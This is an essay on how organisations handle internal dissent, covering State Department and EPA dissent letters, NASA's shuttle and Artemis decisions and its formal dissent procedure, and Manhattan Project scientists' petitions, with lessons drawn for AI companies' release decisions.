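The Kabul compromise seems right for an inquiry after the event. Overseers saw the warning but not the names, which they did not need to judge how officials had responded. The NRC considers publication at the dissenter's request, which lets the person most at risk decide whether to seek it but does not help an investigator when the dissenter prefers silence.

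### The dissents of 2025

The next large message opposed the Trump administration's dismantling of USAID. More than 700 people signed it in March 2025, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. They asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop the dismantling and release frozen aid. They also warned of danger to American personnel abroad and to millions of people who depended on the aid, according to a Reuters report carried in Arab News' *Hundreds of US diplomats join letter to Rubio*.

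The administration still folded what remained of the agency into the State Department. Ten officers who submitted the message later won AFSA's award for constructive dissent, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026). One of them, Andrea Capellán, told the Journal that Rubio had publicly denied the message existed. Another, Sam Kraegel, called signing "terrifying" and said the signers had expected to lose their jobs, "and then we did anyway" (Murphy, 2025, *AFSA Honors RIFed AID Staff for Constructive Dissent*). The layoffs also hit people who had not signed, so his case isn't evidence of reprisal, but it does show how little protection for dissenters helps when the organisation is closing.

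Employees at other federal agencies have dissented publicly. In June 2025, nearly 300 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff signed a "Declaration of Dissent" to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, some of them anonymously. They accused the administration of "recklessly undermining" the agency's mission, according to Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025). Government Executive's *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups* (2026) reports that the number of signatories later passed 600.

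On 3 July the EPA put about 140 signers on leave and told them they were under investigation, according to a senators' letter released by the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen. The agency said it would not tolerate officials undermining the administration's agenda. In September it suspended about 100 people for two weeks without pay, according to union figures in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025). It also dismissed around 15 people according to Government Executive, or 20 according to the senators. The agency said it dismissed these people, rather than suspending them, because they had "public-facing" roles.

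The senators argue that the signers spoke in a personal capacity and that the EPA has produced no evidence that they used official resources. An agency employment lawyer warned against retaliation the day before the EPA acted, according to Common Dreams' *Blockbuster New Documents Show EPA Employees Should Never Have Been Fired* (2026), which relays emails obtained by E&E News. If that account is accurate, the agency's leaders acted despite knowing the legal risk.

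Six of the dismissed employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' cases, and dozens of suspended colleagues later challenged their punishment there. In July 2026, seven former employees sued to get their jobs back. They claim that the EPA chose them for dismissal because they had fewer job protections (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). No ruling in the lawsuit appears to have become public by early December. Unlike staff at a private AI company, the former EPA employees can at least invoke the constitutional right to free speech against their employer.

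Other agencies responded differently to similar letters. PEER, a group that represents some of the dismissed EPA staff, says that signers at NASA and the National Science Foundation faced no discipline. Most signers at the National Institutes of Health were not disciplined either, though one spent about six months on paid leave. The Federal Emergency Management Agency kept more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months before reinstating them. Because outcomes vary this much, an employee deciding whether to sign has to guess how her agency's leaders will react.

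### The channel in 2026

On paper, the Dissent Channel has survived. A section of the manual dated November 2025 still allows staff to use it "without fear of pressure or penalty" (State Department, 2025). The September text of the State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) exempts messages in the internal dissent channel from advance review.

The same rules make public dissent difficult. Employees must submit any public comment on current foreign policy for review before publishing it, even if they are writing in a personal capacity. Review can take two working days for a social media post and 15 for an article. In rare cases the department may prohibit publication, and employees who complete the review can still be disciplined for what they publish. The internal channel therefore matters more to serving diplomats than it would if they could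 speak freely in public.

Diplomats may not trust the promise. In a 2025 AFSA survey of more than 2,100 diplomats, 98% reported low morale (Kelemen, 2025, *Survey finds low morale among U.S. diplomats after sweeping job cuts*). Nearly a third had reconsidered their career plans, and fear of retaliation was among the reasons (AFSA, *New Report Finds U.S. Foreign Service at a Breaking Point*). The results were largely unchanged a year later, when about 97% said morale at their workplace had declined (Heckman, 2026, *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership*). AFSA opposes the job cuts and has lost its bargaining rights under this administration, so it is not neutral. Low morale also has many causes besides fear of speaking up.

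The department has lost many of its most experienced people as well. The Senior Foreign Service shrank from about 1,200 members in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. Junior officers now have fewer senior colleagues who might back a dissent with their own standing, as Blood did. In a post by The Steady State (2026), an advocacy group, former ambassador Bob Cekuta says diplomats "now feel afraid to tell Washington the truth". A yearly count of dissent messages would help test his claim, but the department does not routinely publish one.

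## NASA's procedure for dissent before a launch

A rocket launch is much like a model release in that it has a date, is expensive to delay, and can't be fully undone. NASA has twice lost a space shuttle crew after engineers raised concerns that failed to persuade their managers or never reached the people in charge. After the second accident, NASA gave its technical experts more independence from project managers, and it now has written rules for taking a dissent to more senior officials.

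### The night before Challenger

The shuttle Challenger was due to lift off from Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint to keep the burning gas inside. The afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). That evening they argued for a delay in a telephone conference with managers in Florida and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters.

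The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later questioned the main participants. The engineers had argued that cold O-rings might seal too late. When a booster ignites, its joints flex, and the O-rings must move into place within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too late, hot gas could get past it, and by then the second ring might not seal either. On the coldest previous launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past the first ring than on any other flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, therefore recommended against launching with the rings below that temperature.

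Someone on the line pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also let soot through, which weakened the evidence. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify the effect when NASA asked him to. He had been trying to get the relevant test data since October.

The discussion also left out the flights with no damage, which another chapter of the commission's report added. Only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above showed heat damage to the O-rings, while every launch below that temperature did. This comparison would have made the engineers' case much stronger and needed only records that NASA and Thiokol already had. People who object at short notice may need help analysing their evidence as much as they need a hearing.

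Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

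The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

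Lund told the commission that contractors normally had to convince Marshall that their equipment was ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could have proved that, because the cold made failure more likely but not certain. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that most of the seals held even on the day of the launch, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. If a launch goes ahead unless someone proves that it will fail, almost no risk of this kind will stop it.

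The objection also did not reach more senior managers. Late that night Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that the issue belonged at his level and had been resolved there. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all said they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

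Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Two of those managers, Lund and Mason, remembered a calm, rational discussion. Nobody had told the launch director about the temperature limit. He later said he would have stopped the launch if he had known, though hindsight may have influenced his answer.

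### The missing pictures of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Film showed the impact but not the damage, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. According to a NASA teaching case (2011), the military's equipment was far better than NASA's, and a formal procedure for requesting it had long existed. The accident investigators counted three separate requests for pictures and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage (reprinted by Spaceflight Now).

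NASA never obtained the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, ended the approach to the military after she found no one with a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers analysing the impact wanted them, but had asked through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) describes the same reversal of the burden of proof as before the Challenger launch. Managers wanted evidence of danger before they would request pictures of the shuttle, but the engineers needed the pictures to get that evidence. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the analysis, wrote an email calling the refusal to request pictures wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. Detert and Edmondson later identified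 the belief that employees should not bypass their bosses in their study of silence at work.

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The crew might have died even if managers had answered the engineers differently. The board thought another shuttle could perhaps have reached the crew in time if managers had discovered the damage early, but the rescue would have been difficult and risky.

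NASA strengthened its safety organisation after the Challenger accident, but *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003) found that the shuttle programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. Those staff depended on the programme for much of their funding.

### Technical authorities and formal dissent

The board recommended that NASA headquarters fund an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Before Challenger, Mulloy had been able to restrict launches because of O-ring damage and then waive the restriction himself for six flights in a row.

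NASA eventually created technical authorities in engineering, safety, and health and medicine. These specialists follow a project closely but do not answer to its manager. Their funding comes from outside the project, and they report through a separate chain to the Administrator, who heads NASA. When a decision leaves a risk to people, the relevant authority must agree on technical grounds that the risk is acceptable. The people who would bear the risk, or their representative, must also consent. The project manager remains responsible for whether the project succeeds.

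The rules on dissent are in NPR 7120.5, NASA's directive on managing space flight programmes. A team member has three choices about a decision: to agree, to disagree but fully support it, or to disagree and file a formal dissent, which earlier versions called a dissenting opinion. The second choice lets people accept that they have lost an argument without pretending to have changed their minds. The third starts a procedure:

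1. The dissenter judges that the issue is important enough for higher management to review, and asks for a recorded decision.
2. The two sides write a joint document. It covers the facts they agree on, their competing positions and reasons, the likely consequences, and what each side recommends.
3. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice of it.
4. Management records its decision and sends it to the dissenter and the managers who received notice. The decision becomes part of the project's record.
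5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal upward, as far as the Administrator.

If the matter is urgent, the two sides can present it orally to all the affected groups and write it up afterwards. An objection can therefore get a hearing within hours, much faster than a panel review at the nuclear regulator. Unlike the regulator's non-concurrence form, the joint document also requires both sides to establish which facts they dispute.

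Under these rules, a formal dissent from the Challenger decision would have gone to Aldrich, and Moore would have received notice. But someone would still have had to file it, and Boisjoly told the commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide, so he saw no point in doing anything more.

The system depends on technical authorities with enough expertise and standing to challenge a project. In its 2025 report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, listed technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges, according to a NASA release.

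### The decision to bring Starliner home empty

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last about eight days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached, and it temporarily lost the ability to move forward. Four recovered, so it could dock. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts should return in the capsule.

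Staff disagreed strongly. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, later said that parts of NASA involved in the decision "were not in concurrence". He added that many staff believed the only goal was to find a way to bring the crew home in Starliner, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, an Ars Technica report. In August NASA decided to send the capsule back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

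The disagreement probably affected this decision, because the outcome went against what many staff thought the managers wanted. But engineers were still testing thrusters and studying the results that summer, so new data may have mattered as much as the disagreement. It is also unclear whether anyone filed a formal dissent.

The sceptics were right that the safety margin was narrow, even though the capsule landed safely. Another thruster failed during the return, this time in the section that would have carried the crew. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes NASA's investigators as finding that the failure of the one remaining backup would have killed anyone on board.

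In early 2025 the safety panel's annual report commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* (Tribou, 2025). The investigation that NASA published in February 2026 gave a much worse picture of the agency's culture. Its organisational review drew on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to engineers.

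Interviewees described shouting in meetings, and one said that arguing for an opposing position felt like "pushing a rock uphill". The meetings had no published agendas, so people felt they had to attend every one to avoid missing the decision. Some thought NASA was having to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Lund had described the same reversal 40 years earlier. SpaceQ's summary of the report adds that staff saw leaders as dismissive of dissent, that NASA and Boeing shared data selectively, and that overlapping roles made it unclear who had authority to decide.

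NASA already had technical authorities and a dissent rule at the time of these events. The investigators partly blamed the programme's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts, which led it to accept more risk. The schedule probably made things worse, since the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch date. An engineer who is always a few months from a launch never has a convenient time to object, and the same must be true at an AI company that releases models every few weeks.

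These interviews record how people felt, and some managers may remember the meetings differently. Jared Isaacman, the Administrator who released the report, was criticising decisions made under a predecessor. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) notes that he had also flown twice in the competing SpaceX capsule. But the investigation started in February 2025, ten months before he took office, and he blamed NASA as well as Boeing.

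Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details. He classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. The safety panel had already argued that NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after the docking, because that would have put its safety office in charge of the investigation. The panel formally recommended a rule requiring prompt declarations, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. Such a rule would help dissenters by moving the investigation away from the managers who most want the flight to succeed. In June 2026 NASA and Boeing were still working through the investigation's findings, and the next Starliner flight could be up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

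### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA flew its Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew in 2022. The heat shield should have worn away evenly during re-entry, but chunks of it came off. The public did not see pictures of the damage until NASA's inspector general published them in May 2024, nearly a year and a half after the flight.

For Artemis II, the first flight with astronauts, NASA decided to use a nearly identical shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that the new path was meant to avoid the heating that had caused the damage. NASA also published a heavily redacted independent review of the problem.

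Two former astronauts agreed that the heat shield was flawed but disagreed about whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Charles Camarda, a heat shield expert, wanted NASA to test the new path without a crew first. Danny Olivas, who had served on the independent review team, called the shield "deviant" and said NASA would not choose to give it to astronauts, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. But he thought NASA had done enough work to justify the flight.

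Soon after taking office, Isaacman invited both men to meet NASA's engineers and the chair of the review team, according to *Is Orion's heat shield really safe*, another Ars Technica report. The meeting on 8 January 2026 lasted more than three hours, and Isaacman attended much of it. He said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly and hoped that access to the experts would ease the critics' concerns, according to Ars Technica, as quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*. Near the end, the engineers agreed to discuss their analysis of what would happen if large pieces of the shield failed.

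Camarda is much angrier in his own account, *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*. He had expected a technical debate and says he was not allowed to present his case. Isaacman gave the critics more access than most organisations would, and they could question the people who had done the analysis. But according to both accounts, he had made up his mind before the meeting, so it could not work as a dissent procedure. As a former employee, Camarda also had no right to a written answer under NASA's rule.

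Camarda's objection did not change the decision, and Artemis II launched with its crew on 1 April. NASA had already changed the re-entry path because of the damage found after the first flight, not because of his objection. The crew returned safely, but this does not prove Camarda wrong, since shuttles with damaged O-rings had also landed safely before Challenger. Before re-entry, Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, told National Geographic that he expected the shield to lose some charred material, but much less than in 2022. Checking the recovered shield against that prediction is a better test. If Camarda had objected through the formal procedure, the record would also contain his prediction and his reasons for it.

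### How far a model release resembles a launch

AI companies could adopt the joint document and the notice to two levels of management almost unchanged. The engineer with five days before a launch could work with the testers to write down, within a day, what they agree on and what they dispute. At OpenAI, if the document went to the chief executive, the board would receive notice.

A technical authority would be harder to create, since OpenAI's leaders can now decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group. An equivalent of NASA's system would give safety reviewers a budget that the product teams don't control and require the reviewers' agreement before a release. At NASA, both reporting lines end with the Administrator, so the system offers little protection when the Administrator favours a launch.

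NASA's engineers also have physical evidence. Boisjoly had inspected the sooty joints himself, whereas the testers who thought GPT-4o felt off had only their impressions. But an AI company can run a model thousands of times before releasing it, which NASA couldn't do with a shuttle to see how often a seal fails. The company can often turn a vague worry into a measurement within days if someone has the time and computing power. The joint document could specify which test would settle the disagreement.

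People at NASA mostly agree on what counts as failure. With some exceptions, a mishap is Type A if it causes at least $2 million in damage, destroys a crewed vehicle, or involves an unexpected loss of controlled flight. AI companies have thresholds for extreme harms, but their staff may disagree about whether a flattering chatbot is a failure. A company could reduce such disagreement by writing down before a release what result would count as a failure, so that both sides could later check their predictions.

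Public investigations are also much less common in AI. The Challenger and Columbia investigators did not work for the managers they criticised, and published enough evidence for outsiders to question their conclusions. Even NASA's own report on Starliner is more than 300 pages long. When an AI company rejects an objection and nothing obvious goes wrong, its staff may never learn how close the objector was to being right.

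AI also has no real counterpart to astronauts' consent. Astronauts know that spaceflight is dangerous, receive detailed briefings and can refuse to fly. Most people whom a dangerous model could harm will never hear about the argument before its release, and nobody at the meeting represents them.

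## The atomic scientists of 1945 and the comparison with censorship

In the summer of 1945, some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, tried to change how their government would use it. Like AI researchers who oppose a release, they knew of a danger before the public did and worked under secrecy rules. But people can also use the wartime comparison to justify silence, because most accept that a country at war must keep some secrets. Whether that reasoning applies to a company depends on what the wartime rules protected and who made them.

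### The Chicago committee and the panel's reply

The objections came mainly from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which had developed the reactors that made plutonium. By 1945 its most urgent work was finished, so its scientists had more time to think about the bomb's use than those at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, who were still rushing to assemble it. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, writes that the Chicago scientists' fear of a German bomb was giving way to fear of a postwar arms race.

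On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff the next day. Seven of them formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel prizewinner, and finished a report on 11 June.

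Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) felt obliged to speak out in *The Franck Report* because they belonged to a small group that knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They did not claim authority on national policy.

Their argument was mostly strategic. Foreign physicists understood the basic science, so secrecy could protect an American monopoly for only a few years. After that, the country's safety would depend on an international agreement to control nuclear weapons, and other governments would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could use the bomb if those nations and the American public approved. If an international agreement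 was unattainable, the committee thought it might be better to postpone even a demonstration, because other countries would start racing in earnest to build their own bombs once they knew it worked.

The committee's prediction that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start held up well, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Its doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance looks weaker in hindsight. Japan announced its surrender nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima, though the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan in the meantime and historians still dispute which event mattered more.

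Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a note that raised doubts about its recommendations but urged him to study it, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Four days later the Interim Committee's scientific panel gave its own advice. Its members were Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another and summarised both positions. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no claim to special competence in political or military problems.

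The panel answered quickly and was candid about the disagreement. But it barely discussed the arms race that the Chicago committee had predicted, and Compton helped reject an objection he had just forwarded. The panel's judgement about demonstrations also rested on little research. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) points out that the project put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into working out how to end the war with them without bloodshed. Like the Challenger engineers, the Chicago scientists had to argue for an alternative that nobody had given them the means to develop.

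The Interim Committee reaffirmed its position on 21 June. George Harrison, an aide to Stimson, did not summarise the Franck Report's main arguments for him until 26 June. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the report, later described the scientists as surrounded by a "soundproof wall", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

Better access might not have changed the decision, however. On 27 June Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning. Harrison sent Bard's memorandum to Stimson the next day, but it did not change the plan either. The National Security Archive cites the historian Barton Bernstein's view that the president's circle never questioned whether using such a weapon was legitimate, and so felt no need to look for alternatives.

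### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped to start the American bomb project. In early July he began collecting signatures for a direct appeal to President Harry Truman. The first version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. It gathered 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard rewrote it to win broader support.

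Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked for less. This version, dated 17 July, asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Truman would then decide in light of his moral responsibilities. The list in the National Archives has 70 names, including Szilard's. Other accounts give 67, 68 or 88, partly because several drafts circulated. The signers ranged from Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, to eleven people whose title was junior chemist or junior physicist. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee signed, Szilard and J. J. Nickson. The others may have preferred a strategic argument to a moral appeal.

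The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, a physicist there, had told Szilard in a letter of 2 July that he would do nothing. Szilard's objections had not convinced him, and he thought that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to show people that the next war would be fatal. He also wrote that the "accident" of having developed the weapon gave scientists no right to a say in its use, and that their duty was to make the facts public so that the people could decide.

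Teller later gave a different explanation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that he told an interviewer he had meant to collect signatures until Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists knew too little to meddle in politics. Both explanations could be partly true, because Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter with a note that they agreed on the main points. But the letter is better evidence than a memory recorded decades later, and Wellerstein regards some of Teller's later claims to have opposed the bombing as revisionist. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea of the petition but felt the military had already decided. Some employees in Milliken's interviews gave the same reason for staying silent.

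Many people at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, were willing to sign the petition, but the army stopped it. The army said the text was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through the chain of command. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to *Unexpected Opposition*, an account on the Atomic Archive website, Groves held it until 1 August. The army had received its order to use the bomb a week earlier. Stimson's office filed the petition as secret, and Truman never saw it. The government kept Szilard's own copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) classified until 1957.

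If Truman had read the petition, he could have replied that he was already meeting its main demand. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. Szilard could have answered that the terms didn't address the emperor's future, which mattered most to Japan's leaders, and gave no hint of an atomic bomb. Because Groves kept the petition, nobody had to have that argument before the attack.

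### What the signers risked

In the *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard told colleagues at other sites that they could speak without risking life or liberty, though they might displease the people in charge. On the same day, Groves wrote to ask Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, what Szilard had discussed with him in 1943. Dannen (1995) explains in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had revealed secrets at that meeting. Cherwell answered that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

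Groves had distrusted Szilard for years and kept him under surveillance, so the petition may not have prompted the inquiry. But a colleague who heard of the inquiry would have struggled to tell whether security or dissent had prompted it, as with the leak inquiry at OpenAI in 2026.

The army also drew up two lists of the signers, probably in late 1945 and late 1946. The lists sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the text of the petition, concludes that the army probably used the lists for retaliation, but they don't show what it did to the people on them. Few of the signers continued in weapons work after the war. Many could not get a security clearance and others had moral objections, but nobody seems to have counted how many belonged to each group.

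### A poll that both sides could claim

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a senior colleague in Chicago, to find out what the rest of the laboratory thought. Daniels reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945). The published memorandum dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday.

| Proposed use of the new weapons | Votes | Share |
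|---|---|---|
| Whatever is militarily most effective in bringing quick surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| An experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| A public experimental demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
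| No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

The first three options all allowed full military use in the end, and 87% of voters chose one of them. But 83% chose an option that began with some kind of demonstration. *Unexpected Opposition* describes the 87% figure as manipulation. The sum is correct but misleading on its own, because it combines people who wanted an immediate attack with people who wanted to avoid one.

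The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could mean an explosion over open country, an attack on an isolated base, or the destruction of one city as a warning to the others. Some of its supporters might have been horrified by Hiroshima, while others might have thought it was what they had voted for. The question referred only to "any new weapons that may develop", according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe*. It did not mention atomic bombs or describe what they would do.

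Section chiefs showed the options to people individually, so the poll measured first reactions without debate. The petition asked for the surrender terms to be published first, but the poll did not offer that option. Although the results are good evidence that the Chicago scientists did not share one view, they do little to support or undermine Szilard's proposal.

### Who knew enough to object

More than 100,000 people worked for the Manhattan Project, and most of them could not have signed a petition about the bomb because they did not know they were helping to build it. Groves enforced compartmentalisation, restricting each person's knowledge to what their task required. This slowed spies down, but it also limited who could dissent. A technician who monitored dials at Oak Ridge did not know enough to object. The Chicago physicists did, because they had worked on the chain reaction from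 the beginning and could calculate what it would do.

Szilard thought that knowing about the bomb gave the scientists a special responsibility. The public could not object to a weapon it had never heard of, so only the citizens who knew about it could form an opinion. Oppenheimer and the panel thought instead that technical knowledge didn't qualify anyone to judge war or diplomacy.

Oppenheimer had a point about how little the scientists knew. The army was reading Japan's diplomatic cables, and the Soviet Union had secretly promised to enter the war. Both facts bore on whether Japan might surrender without an atomic attack, and Szilard could not have taken either into account. But the scientists' ignorance was largely the result of government secrecy. An organisation that withholds information from its staff can almost always say that their objections are uninformed. Before rejecting an objection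 on those grounds, it should at least have someone who knows the withheld facts check whether they change the conclusion.

### What wartime censorship left open

Officials who have good reason to keep military secrets, such as the date a convoy sails, may also use the same powers for political censorship, to hide the government's mistakes or silence its critics. The army did both when Rabinowitch asked to publish the Franck Report in 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes eight changes that the army required. Some removed references to thorium, a possible source of nuclear fuel that Groves was secretly trying to buy up. But the army also cut a sentence about the "fateful importance" of how the world first learned of the bomb, which revealed nothing technical. Censors had crossed out another sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until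 2014. It appears to be a warning that using the bomb early and without notice might make other nations "regard us as a nascent Germany".

American newspapers worked under a narrower system. Byron Price, a former Associated Press editor, ran the US Office of Censorship, which was founded in December 1941. Through its press code, the office asked editors not to print certain facts, such as troop movements and ship positions, unless the responsible officials had released them. The code was voluntary and carried no penalties of its own, although the office had legal power to censor mail and cables to other countries. In *Secrets of Victory* (2001), the historian Michael Sweeney found that no print journalist deliberately broke the code after understanding its purpose.

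Price did not see censoring opinion as part of his job, and newspapers continued to attack how President Franklin Roosevelt ran the war. But in June 1943 he asked editors not to mention atomic energy or uranium. Newspapers could still criticise almost any decision outside the atomic project, and few readers could have noticed the restriction because the project was secret.

British politicians argued openly even when they feared invasion. In May 1940 the House of Commons debated the failed campaign in Norway for two days. The government's majority fell to 81, and Neville Chamberlain resigned as prime minister. In July 1942, after the loss of Tobruk in North Africa, members debated a motion of no confidence in the direction of the war. Churchill defeated it by 475 votes to 25. When a debate depended on secret information, the Commons could exclude the press and public and forbid members to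 repeat what they heard. Churchill used such a session in December 1942 to defend an unpopular deal with Admiral Darlan, a French leader who had collaborated with Germany.

The British government sometimes suppressed opinions as well as secrets. It banned the communist Daily Worker for more than a year and a half, and in 1942 it threatened to close the Daily Mirror over a cartoon that it took as an attack on the war effort. Still, Parliament's secret sessions are a useful precedent for companies, because they protected information by limiting who could hear it and left members free to say what they thought. Members could also bring down the government, which gave ministers a reason to listen that an AI company's executives don't have.

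The United States had behaved much worse in the First World War, when it prosecuted about 2,000 people under espionage and sedition laws, many of them merely for criticising the war. Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, responded in *Freedom of Speech in War Time* (1919). He argued that free speech serves the speaker, who needs to express opinions on vital matters, and also the country, which needs the truth to choose the wisest course and carry it out well. He thought the country's interest in free speech was especially important in wartime. Chafee accepted that a government could restrict speech that seriously endangered public safety, but he wanted judges to weigh that danger against what the country would lose by not hearing the criticism.

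### How closely an AI lab resembles the Manhattan Project

AI companies, like the atomic scientists, often justify their speed by the fear that a less scrupulous rival will get there first. An objection can then look like help for that rival. But the Manhattan Project continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when nobody else was close to a bomb. Szilard's petition opened with this point. People may keep racing after their reason for it has gone, so an objector can fairly ask a company for evidence that its rivals are close behind.

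The Manhattan Project had secrets to protect, and so do AI labs. Soviet agents at Los Alamos passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and a thief who copied a model's weights could avoid most of the cost of training it. But Groves spent effort watching Szilard, who argued openly, while Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging spy, drew no attention as a dissenter. One case can't establish a rule, but security staff should be wary of treating outspoken people as likely leakers.

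Relatively few people know the most sensitive facts about a new AI model. At Anthropic, for example, the complete risk report may go to as few as 200 employees. But the public is far better informed than it was in 1945. Anyone can read about AI companies, use many of their models and demand that governments regulate them. AI researchers are therefore rarely the only citizens able to object, except when the decision concerns an unreleased model or an unpublished test result.

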